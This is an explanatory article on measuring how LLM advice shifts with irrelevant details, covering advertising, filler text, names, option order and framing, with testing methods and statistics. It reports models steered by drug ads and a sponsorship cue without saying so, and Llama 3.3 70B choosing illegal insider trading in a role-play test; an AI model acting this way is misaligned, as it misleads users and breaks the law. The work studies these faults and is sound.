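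When the models had to recommend one of four named drugs, they chose the advertised one 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to being chosen every time. A case is one model answering one scenario, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). Twelve models and 33 scenarios make at most 396 cases, so complete reversals were rare.

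The effect also varied widely between companies. In an earlier version of the study, advertising moved Google's models by 29.8 percentage points, OpenAI's by 10.9 and Anthropic's by about 2, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. For someone choosing a model for medical questions, these figures would be more useful than the overall average of 12.6.

Reading an answer often wouldn't reveal the advertisement's effect, because the models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other answers. Some of that gap is expected, because a model that recommends a drug will usually list its benefits even if it hasn't read an advertisement for it.

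Omar was surprised by how reasonable the answers looked. The shift often happened among drugs that were all medically appropriate. Suppose guidelines allow any of the four drugs, and 1,000 patients with the same condition ask for advice. At the study's average rates, a model would recommend a given drug to 350 of them without an advertisement for it, and to 476 with one. A doctor who reviewed the 476 answers would find a suitable drug and sensible reasons in every one. But at least 126 of them, about a quarter, would have named a different drug without the advertisement, and the doctor couldn't tell which from the answers.

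Checking that a recommended drug is medically acceptable doesn't show how the model chose it over other acceptable drugs. That choice can matter because two appropriate drugs may differ in price, side effects or how often the patient has to take them. Even if they are identical for the patient, the recommended drug's manufacturer gains sales from advice that the patient believes to be independent. The researchers didn't examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or health.

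The study gives good evidence that advertising can steer a model's choice between reasonable treatments. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly worse drugs, which fits the near-tie explanation and makes the result less alarming.

### Stable averages, changed answers

Gourabathina and colleagues found that altering the patient messages caused more patients to be wrongly told to stay at home but did not change overall accuracy. The alterations must also have corrected about as many errors elsewhere.

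Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this kind of cancellation directly in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put a long string of meaningless invented words in front of exam questions and, for each question, compared the share of correct answers with and without the added text.

The invented numbers below show how the cancellation works when each question has a success rate instead of a single answer.

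| Questions | Correct without the added text | Correct with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that get harder for the model | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| 10 that get easier for the model | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| 80 that stay the same | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| All 100 | 77% | 77% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues use two measures that avoid the cancellation. If $\Delta_i$ is the change on question $i$ and there are $N$ questions, their *instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

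$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

In the invented example, that is 8 points. Their other measure is the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls, which is 40 points here.

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. The researchers sampled each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it. To estimate how much change would appear by chance, they resampled the answers given without the text as if they had come from both conditions, then subtracted this estimate from each measure.

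In July 2026 they reported results for eight models. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro didn't change on average, but its accuracy on a question typically changed by 4.3 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7. GPT-5.5, the most stable of the models tested without reasoning, gained 0.3 points overall but lost 10.0 on its worst tenth. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 53.2 on its worst tenth.

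These models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, though its answers to some questions still got considerably worse. On the other hand, the method counts only whether an answer is right, so it misses switches from one wrong answer to another. In advice, where the options may all be defensible, such a switch would also count as a changed recommendation.

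It is also hard to predict which questions will be affected. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were, on average, uncorrelated with the changes in another. Questions that a model answered inconsistently to begin with tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.21 when the researchers used separate runs to measure inconsistency and change. This weakly supports the idea that near ties are more fragile, but inconsistency barely predicted whether a question would get easier or harder.

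### A company's name

A name can have a much larger effect than meaningless text, at least on a model that has no firm preference. In late 2025, testers gave seven models a role-play about managing investments for a company in financial trouble. In it, a colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger, and buying shares on the tip would be illegal. The testers ran each version 300 times and recorded how often the model broke the law.

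Llama 3.3 70B chose the illegal option in 43.0% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners, 53.0% when it was Granite Capital, 77.3% when it was WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% when it was Phoenix Asset Management. A company's name is not a good reason to break the law. With 300 runs per name, chance would rarely move a rate more than about 6 points from its true value, so it can't explain the 45-point gap between Meridian and Phoenix.

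The testers also reworded the scenario and changed its formatting. Rewording generally had a larger effect than changing names, though some full rewrites also altered minor numbers, such as how far a share price fell. Three models never broke the law in one version of the scenario but broke it in 70% to 88% of runs in another.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet refused to trade on the tip however the testers presented the scenario. Similarly, reversing the options made almost no difference to GPT-5's answers on two strategy questions. But refusing to commit one well-known kind of crime doesn't show that a model is steady on ordinary questions.

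Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and many stronger models have appeared since. The test also asked the model to act rather than advise. The result shows that a name can matter a great deal, but the 45 points are not a reliable estimate for a current assistant.

### Style, names, persuasion and filler

Persuasive text, such as a drug advertisement or a hint from the company running the assistant, promotes a known option. Its effect is therefore relatively easy to find by comparing how often the model picks that option with and without the text. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild cue about sponsorship in the hidden instructions that an assistant receives before the user's question. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much, 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure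 fell to 1.0%. The models could evidently compare the flights well enough, but the cue affected their recommendations when nobody asked for a comparison. A cue from the company running the assistant is not quite the same as a stray detail, however, because models learn to follow that company's instructions.

The effects of names are less predictable. People would expect a famous brand to beat an unknown one, but hardly anyone would guess that the name Phoenix leads to more crime than the name Granite. Testing only two names could miss the effect if both shift the recommendation in the same direction.

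Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offer a way to compare a name with persuasive text, by expressing both in customer ratings. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the well-known brands won every time. That looks like an overwhelming bias, but it disappeared when a competitor had an advantage of less than 0.1 stars in its rating. Marketing language that appealed to authority, including invented clinical evidence, was worth about 0.17 stars. So a detail can decide 100% of choices between identical products and still carry very little weight. (A brand's reputation may also be a fair reason to choose it when a buyer has nothing else to go on.)

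Changes of style leave the facts alone but alter much of the text that the model reads. It is hard to predict which way they will shift the advice, so the drift away from clinic visits was a useful finding. Newer models vary widely in how well they handle strange text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), distorting competition maths problems lowered accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of those distortions were far more severe than a patient's typos, so the figures don't show how the same models would treat a message in lower case. Style can also suggest who is writing, and models' answers can depend on the writer's role. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models, models answering an open question about treatment for binge eating recommended the approved drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients,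 a difference that may be partly justified.

Filler is often harmless on average, but Zhang and colleagues found measurable changes in individual answers after adding only ten tokens of invented words, and more text generally made the changes larger. The kind of filler also matters. Qu and Gomes found that a neutral clause distracted Llama 3.3 70B less than one that seemed relevant to the problem, although both had the same length and contained the same numbers. When Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of filler on GPT-5.4, a series of earlier, unrelated questions with the model's answers was the most disruptive overall. People unintentionally add this kind of filler when they ask for advice at the end of a long chat about other things.

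## Writing versions of a question that should get the same advice

Software engineers can test a program without knowing the correct outputs by using *metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,316 still knows that the program must give the same result for −7,316.

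In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language software with a method called CheckList. Two of its test types need no answer key. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, they swapped place names in tweets to airlines and checked whether software that rates tweets as positive or negative changed its rating. Google's commercial service at the time failed 20.8% of these tests. A *directional test* makes a change that should push the output a particular way. When they added insults such as "You are lame" to the tweets, Google's service gave a clearly more positive rating in 34.6% of cases. That software is long out of date, but both types of test can also be used on advice.

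A model that always gives the same advice, like the earlier program that recommended tablets to everybody, passes every invariance test but fails any directional test that requires a different answer. The insult test counts a failure only when the rating rises, so a program that rated every tweet the same would pass it. A directional test of advice should require the recommendation to change, not just forbid a change in the wrong direction.

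A tester can build both kinds of test from one decision, in this order:

1. Write down the decision, the options and every fact that bears on it, including what the person wants.
2. List what may vary without giving a reason to change the advice, and write down why for each item.
3. Write the versions, changing one thing at a time.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the model's answers whether the versions give the same reasons for and against each option.
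5. Add controls, in which a changed fact ought to change the advice.

Each version needs a fresh conversation because a model that can see its earlier answer often tries to stay consistent with it, as *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) points out. The paper's prompts also show why the controls have to be kept apart from the equivalent versions. In one pair, a self-driving car can avoid five pedestrians by swerving into one other person in the first prompt and two in the second. A model may have a good reason to swerve when the car would hit one person but not when it would hit two.

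### Deciding that a detail is irrelevant

Before adding a detail, the tester should try to write the best argument a sensible adviser could give for changing the advice because of it. If the argument is any good, the detail belongs among the controls. A tester who waits until after the test may be tempted to call a detail relevant just because the model responded to it.

Often a detail matters only because it hints at something else. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports a University of Waterloo study in which models were four times as likely to recommend an electric car to someone who had owned one before. The models could have been flattering the user, but a previous owner may also have a charger at home and know that the range is sufficient. A tester can include those facts in both versions of the question, so that past ownership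 adds much less information.

Professional rules sometimes determine whether two versions of a question should get the same advice. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) used 24 professional codes and regulatory documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. They wrote some scenarios in which a recognised exception changes what the professional should do, and others in which a detail changes, such as how much is at stake, but the rule does not. Some rules depend on how serious the situation is. For example, a doctor may be allowed to break a confidence to prevent grave harm but not minor harm. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore kept the low-stakes and high-stakes versions on the same side of the rule's threshold.

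The twelve models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 95.9% for following the rules in the main test. In the separate test of stakes, they scored 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. Some models' scores changed far more. On a doctor's duty to be honest with patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.0% at high stakes and 92.5% at low stakes. Both models disclosed more when the situation seemed more serious, although the rule was the same. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios, and the documents come mostly from British, American and international bodies, so the scores measure agreement with those documents rather than with ethics in general.

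### When one option is already in place

The hardest detail to classify is that one of the options is what people are already doing. The Waterloo team, which includes the climate researcher Seth Wynes, tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts on climate-related choices. Some prompts set lower emissions against another goal, such as protecting wildlife, and presented the policy either as existing or as new. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models said yes to 70% of plans that were already in place and 34% of new ones. (Anthropocene Magazine says the models were 7.5 times likelier to recommend staying the course. That figure must use a different measure, since 70% is only about twice 34%.)

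There's a good case that this detail should not matter. If a policy's benefits outweigh its harms, they do so whether the government adopted it last year or is considering it today, and people's familiarity with it does not count as a benefit. The models' views on climate can't explain the gap either, because the models favoured the existing policy whether it helped or harmed the climate.

On the other hand, repealing a policy can waste what people spent on complying with it, and adopting one takes money and administrative effort. An existing policy also has a track record, while the effects of a new one are forecasts. In the pair of questions that Anthropocene Magazine quotes, the new policy "will reduce emissions" and the existing one "reduces" them. A cautious adviser could trust the existing policy's benefit more, though by the same reasoning its harm to a threatened species is also more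 certain. Wynes thinks favouring the status quo may be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice.

The two versions are therefore not equivalent, and the 36-point gap is not a flip rate. But switching costs don't fully justify the gap either, because the quoted questions don't mention them. A tester could state in both versions that adopting, keeping or repealing the policy costs nothing extra and that its effects are equally certain. If the gap closed, the original answers probably reflected ordinary costs of change. Any remaining gap would suggest a preference for the familiar. A third version could state a large switching cost as a control, because the advice should then favour leaving things as they are.

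Another weakness of the quoted pair is that one question asks whether to "implement" a policy and the other whether to "repeal" one. A model that answered "no" to everything would reject every new policy and keep every old one, so it would appear strongly biased toward the status quo. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by asking in both directions. For example, it asks whether a clinic should replace its current system with a new one, and also whether the clinic should keep the current system and dismiss the new one. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, which shows that its answers depend on how the question is phrased.

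### When the rewriting changes the question

Writing dozens of versions by hand is slow, so testers often have a model do it. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), by Terragni and two colleagues, used a model for the more complicated changes and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a smaller open model. Of these tests, 18% were marked as failures, but when the researchers checked 967 of the failures by hand, only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that had changed too much or too little. In one case, a misspelling that was supposed to be harmless changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

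Someone has to read the rewritten versions, because running a faulty one again won't expose it. Over ten runs, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewrites came back every time, compared with 21% of the real failures. A question whose meaning has changed should reliably get a different answer, so the most repeatable "flips" in a test may be the ones to distrust.

Such checks can work well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had people review about 1,250 pairs of reworded maths and factual questions, and agreement was above 92% in every collection. Advice is harder to check because a change of tone can itself justify different advice, as with the colourful patient messages. Checkers should therefore decide whether either version gives a reason to advise differently, which is a stricter standard than whether the two mean roughly the same. Mixing in a few pairs with an altered fact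 shows whether the checkers are reading carefully.

### Labels, forced answers and moral judgements

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found several faults in an influential kind of test. An earlier study by Takemoto had used it to ask models which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto concluded that most of them shared some human priorities, such as saving people before pets, but differed from humans on others.

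Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer, whatever (B) contained. This bias toward a label looked like a set of moral values because the original study had not spread the groups evenly between the labels. In dilemmas about age, Case 1 spared the older group 6,385 times and the younger group 2,071 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour the old in 76% of these dilemmas.

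Balancing the groups solves that problem but doesn't reveal whether a model is following the label or the place in the list. If each option keeps its letter when it moves, a model that always picks A will look perfectly consistent. The tester has to move labels and options separately, as in this invented choice between repairing a car and replacing it:

| Listed first | Listed second | A model that always picks the first | A model that always picks A |
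|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repair | B. Replace | Repair | Repair |
| B. Repair | A. Replace | Repair | Replace |
| A. Replace | B. Repair | Replace | Replace |
| B. Replace | A. Repair | Replace | Repair |

Oh and Demberg's results for Mistral 7B show why this is useful. Swapping only the labels changed 10% of its answers, while swapping the contents under fixed labels changed 78%. This pattern fits a preference for a place in the list much better than Oh and Demberg's interpretation, a preference for a particular label. A model that followed the label would have changed its choice after both swaps, as the last column of the table shows.

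Forcing the model to choose also caused problems. About a fifth of Llama 2 7B's replies in the reproduction picked neither case, often because the model wrote that it could not choose, and the scoring excluded them. Oh and Demberg consider refusing a good response in principle. When they tried to prevent refusals by telling the model never to start its reply with "I", 87% of its valid answers differed from its answers to the original prompt. A preference obtained this way may exist only because the model had to give one. Advice tests can avoid this by allowing "either" or "it depends" and counting those answers. This is especially worthwhile because ChatGPT often recommended combining two business strategies when it was free to do so.

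With balanced dilemmas, the larger models showed some preferences, but these often differed from those Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg then tested four open models on 16 versions of each dilemma. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of cases. Requiring 16 identical answers is a strict test, and at a temperature of 0.6 some answers must have changed by chance rather than because of the wording. The model's most stable preferences were for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg's view that the earlier conclusions don't hold therefore seems right for finer claims about age, fitness or social status, but less certain for those two preferences.

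The study also included an easy control, in which the car could either kill people or spare them. The models were highly accurate on this control across the different prompts, so they could evidently follow the instructions. Their answers became unstable when the choice was difficult, as the near-tie explanation would also predict.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Some apparent changes in a model's answers are scoring errors. In the metamorphic tests, the automatic comparison sometimes counted "unknown" and a phrase with the same meaning as different answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that errors like this account for much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 mini, on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 wordings of the instructions. Across these wordings, a common automatic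 scoring method gave Gemma 2 9B accuracies from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

This is strong evidence against rigid scoring, and anyone who reads that a model's accuracy collapsed after a change of wording should check how the researchers marked the answers. It is weaker evidence that the answers are stable, since accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, so each question can be examined separately. Correctness was the same under all 12 sets of instructions for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but on the other 27% of the questions, changing the instructions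 turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, at least once.

The chance of a change between any two of the 12 sets is lower than 27%, but scoring can't explain these changes, because people marked the answers. Hua and colleagues also kept the content of the task fixed, so their results don't bear on added details. *Same Question, Different Answers* found similar instability after filtering its rewordings more and more strictly, which suggests that studies don't find instability just because their rewordings aren't equivalent.

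Having a model judge the answers fixes the rigid matching but adds a source of error, because the judgment can also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models two equivalent sets of judging instructions, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that some such disagreement is only the judge's own variation between identical runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took the majority view of three judges, which produced a 78-point effect of stakes on one type of national-security question, but the judgments from one of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no such effect. They rightly treat the result as an illustration only. For advice, the safest course is to keep the judging instructions identical for every version and have a person read a sample of the supposed flips.

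### One question in six versions

The example below is about choosing between two flats. Version 1 is the reference, and sending it several times measures how much the advice varies when the wording stays the same. Versions 4 and 6 both make Park Street the current home, but only version 6 gives a reason to stay there.

The choice is deliberately easy so that the expected advice is clear. For a closer decision, where the right advice for the reference version is unclear, the tester can write one control for each option, with details that decisively favour that option. A model that always gives the same advice will then fail at least one control.

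| Version | Question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | I can rent a flat on Mill Road for £1,000 a month, a 15-minute walk from my office, or one on Park Street for £900, a 50-minute bus ride away. They are otherwise alike. I commute five days a week, can afford either, and would gladly pay £100 a month to save the time. Which should I choose? | Same advice expected (Mill Road) |
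| 2. Options reversed | I can rent a flat on Park Street for £900 a month, a 50-minute bus ride from my office, or one on Mill Road for £1,000, a 15-minute walk away. They are otherwise alike. I commute five days a week, can afford either, and would gladly pay £100 a month to save the time. Which should I choose? | Same advice expected |
| 3. Irrelevant detail | I can rent a flat on Mill Road for £1,000 a month, a 15-minute walk from my office, or one on Park Street for £900, a 50-minute bus ride away. I viewed Mill Road on Tuesday and Park Street on Thursday. They are otherwise alike. I commute five days a week, can afford either, and would gladly pay £100 a month to save the time. Which should I choose? | Same advice expected |
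| 4. Current home, free to move | I can rent a flat on Mill Road for £1,000 a month, a 15-minute walk from my office, or stay in mine on Park Street for £900, a 50-minute bus ride away. They are otherwise alike. Moving would cost me no money or effort, and I have no attachment to either place. I commute five days a week, can afford either, and would gladly pay £100 a month to save the time. Which should I choose? | Same advice expected |
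| 5. Office moves | I can rent a flat on Mill Road for £1,000 a month, a 50-minute bus ride from my new office, or one on Park Street for £900, a 15-minute walk away. They are otherwise alike. I commute five days a week, can afford either, and would gladly pay £100 a month to save the time. Which should I choose? | Different advice expected (Park Street) |
| 6. Current home, costly to move | I can rent a flat on Mill Road for £1,000 a month, a 15-minute walk from my office, or stay in mine on Park Street for £900, a 50-minute bus ride away. They are otherwise alike. Leaving Park Street this year would mean a £6,000 penalty that I can't pay. I commute five days a week, can afford either rent, and would gladly pay £100 a month to save the time. Which should I choose? | Different advice expected (Park Street) |

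## Running the versions and scoring the differences

One answer to each of the six questions about the flats would be weak evidence, just as the two answers about the Lego children were. The tester has to ask each question more than once and should decide how to count the answers before seeing them.

### Sending the requests

The tester should start every request in a fresh conversation, with any memory of past chats turned off. The model should also generate each answer anew, because some software stores replies and returns the stored copy when the same text comes in again, which would make any model look perfectly consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, turned this storage off before measuring how often models agreed with themselves.

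The time at which a request is sent can also affect the answer. Thinking Machines traced differences in the answers to identical requests back to server load, and Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it. A tester who sent every copy of version 1 in the morning and every copy of version 2 at night could mistake an effect of the time of day for an effect of option order. Shuffling all the requests together removes this risk.

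The temperature should normally be the one that users get. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it, so the researchers ran their task, in which the model wrote test cases for software requirements, three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Repeats are still necessary at temperature 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct texts in roughly 24% of exact repeats at that setting, and Llama 3.1 8B in 9%.

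Two options have only 2 possible orders and three options have 6, so a tester can run them all. Four options have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million. For long lists the usual solution is a *Latin square*, a set of orders in which each option takes each position exactly once. It needs only as many orders as there are options:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
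| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

In this square, every option also comes directly after every other option exactly once. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also gives a Latin square, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders. If B looks better next to A, the rotation can't separate that from an effect of B's position. Liu and colleagues drew a random Latin square for each question in their tests of decision models.

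### What to count

Suppose a test has $N$ cases and asks each one in $K$ orders. If $d_n$ is the number of pairs of orders in which the model gives different answers to case $n$, the flip rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{d_n}{K(K-1)/2}$$

With two orders there is only one pair per case, so $F$ is simply the share of cases that flip.

The *net shift* towards a position measures direction. For two options, it is the change in A's share of the choices when A moves from last place to first:

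$$D = P(\text{A chosen} \mid \text{A first}) - P(\text{A chosen} \mid \text{A last})$$

For longer lists of $K$ options, the tester can compare the share of choices at each position with $1/K$, the share each position would get from a model with no position bias in a balanced set of orders.

The other two measures need an answer key. If $c_n$ is the number of orders in which the model answers case $n$ correctly, then

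$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{c_n}{K} \qquad\quad \text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } c_n = K}{N}$$

A Latin square leaves out most of the possible orders, possibly including the one that makes the model fail. As Liu and colleagues point out, their worst-case figures may therefore be too high, but not too low.

Published studies define the flip rate in several ways. Suppose a model answers A, A, A and B in four orders. Three of the six pairs of answers differ, so the formula above gives 50%. For exam questions, Hanna and Feng counted a question as changed if any order changed the answer, which would give 100%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the share of answers that differ from the most common one, which would give 25%. All three definitions are valid, but comparing rates from studies that use different definitions means very little.

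### An example with 200 cases

Imagine a test of 200 decisions, each with two options, A and B. The tester asks every question once in each order and gets these results:

| | Picks A when B is first | Picks B when B is first |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks A when A is first** | 80 | 40 |
| **Picks B when A is first** | 10 | 70 |

The model gives the same advice in 150 of the 200 cases. In 40 it picks whichever option comes first, and in 10 it picks whichever comes last. That makes 50 flips, a flip rate of 25%.

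With A first, the model picks A in 80 + 40 = 120 cases, or 60%. With B first, it picks A in 80 + 10 = 90 cases, or 45%. The net shift towards first place is therefore 15 percentage points. The flip rate counts flips in both directions, (40 + 10)/200 = 25%, while the net shift subtracts the flips towards last place from those towards first place, (40 − 10)/200 = 15%. The change in A's share doesn't reflect 20 of the 50 flips, because the 10 towards last place cancel out 10 of the 40 towards first place.

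Could chance alone explain why so many more flips went towards first place? The usual check is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the cases that stayed the same and compares the two kinds of flip, $b$ and $c$:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-10)^2}{40+10} = \frac{900}{50} = 18$$

If neither position had an advantage, this number would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, and it would reach 18 about once in 45,000 tests. So the preference for first place is real. But the test only detects an imbalance. With 25 flips each way, the statistic would be zero even though the advice changed in 50 cases, so a zero doesn't show that the advice is steady.

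Now suppose there is an answer key, and 120 of the 150 steady answers are right. With two options, a model that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders, so the 50 cases that flip add an average of 25 correct answers per order. Average accuracy is then (120 + 25)/200 = 72.5%, and worst-case accuracy, which counts only cases the model gets right in both orders, is 120/200 = 60%. The gap of 12.5 points is half the flip rate, as it always is with two options and one correct answer.

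### Subtracting repeat variation

Some of the 50 flips in 200 cases (25%) would probably have happened without any change of order. To find out how many, the tester uses the same 200 cases, sends the identical text twice for each order, and counts the disagreements. If identical texts get different answers 8% of the time, the tester can attribute the remaining 25 − 8 = 17 percentage points to option order.

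Those 17 points are not quite the share of cases that order affects. For a single case, let $p$ be the chance that the model picks A when A is first, and $q$ the chance that it picks A when B is first. Answers to the two orders disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers to the same text disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ in one order and $2q(1-q)$ in the other, which averages $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. The difference is

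$$[p(1-q) + q(1-p)] - [p(1-p) + q(1-q)] = (p-q)^2$$

So the remainder is the average of the squared change in the model's chance of picking A. Very different patterns can produce a remainder of 17 points. Order might completely reverse the model's choice in 17% of the cases, with all the variation between repeats occurring in the others. Or order might matter in 37% of the cases, where the model always picks one option in one order but picks it only 32% of the time in the other, while its choice never varies in the remaining 63%. Distinguishing these patterns would require running each case several times in both orders.

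Squaring makes small effects almost disappear. In the invented near tie at the start, changing the order lowered A's chance from 60% to 45%, a difference many users would care about, but raised the rate of disagreement by only about 2 points. The net shift doesn't have this problem and needs no subtraction, because chance differences between repeats don't systematically favour either place. This is a good reason to report both numbers.

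The baseline has to be measured on the same cases as the test. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the small numerical differences between runs hardly matter when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. A baseline from easy questions would therefore be too low for hard ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because a few comparisons varied widely. The trials also shuffled the order of the answers, so the 13.6% may include some position bias. A majority vote needed 11 trials, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50, and 15 for the most variable questions.

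Extra repeats can't replace extra cases. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 6 points either way on the flip rate and 7 on the net shift. Asking each question 50 times would still test only 200 decisions, not 10,000.

Someone with only one decision to test, such as the choice of flat, can compare how often the model gives each recommendation for each version. This takes more requests than most people would guess. If the model recommended Mill Road in 14 of 20 answers to one version and 9 of 20 to the other, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points. With 100 answers to each version and the same percentages, the margin would be about 13 points.

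### A complete test: chances of success and failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, published in October 2026, is an example of a full test, although it varies framing instead of order. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios in which a person must decide whether to take a risk, and the researchers selected and refined 60 in each of four areas: health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each of these 240 scenarios appears with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each worded three ways, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

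In one scenario, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third, "neutral" version mentions only the positive outcome, as the gain version does, so the researchers rely mainly on the other two. Two people checked that every gain-loss pair described the same decision.

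Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and score risk and confidence. The researchers sent each prompt separately and compared 6,644 sets of answers. The recommendation changed category between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the sets, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%.

| Model | Changed category | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
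| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, raises the average considerably. The average for the other six is still about 27% of the advice. The researchers report using temperature 0 throughout, but GPT-5 reportedly doesn't accept a temperature setting, so its figure may include more chance variation than the others.

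To measure repeat variation, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and sent each version three times to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the same text disagreed 7.1% of the time, and answers to opposite framings disagreed 34.3% of the time. That leaves about 27 points that repeat variation can't explain, which is strong evidence that the framing matters. (Giving both probabilities in every version removed nearly all of the difference.)

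The figures for individual models are less reliable. In the conversational test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category in 14.1% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, which reversed their ranking. With only 32 scenarios, the ranking may depend on which scenarios and wordings the researchers used.

### What a move to "uncertain" means

Nearly all the changes, 98.1%, went to or from "uncertain". The study's counts break down like this:

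| Gain version → loss version | Sets of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |
| Uncertain → no | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes → uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Uncertain → yes, or no → uncertain | 129 | 1.9% |
| Yes → no, or no → yes | 42 | 0.6% |

Leaving aside the 42 reversals, mentioning failure made the models more negative roughly 15 times as often as it made them more positive. The net shift from framing would therefore be almost as large as the rate of change. Changing the option order, by contrast, often causes flips in both directions, so the net shift can hide most of them.

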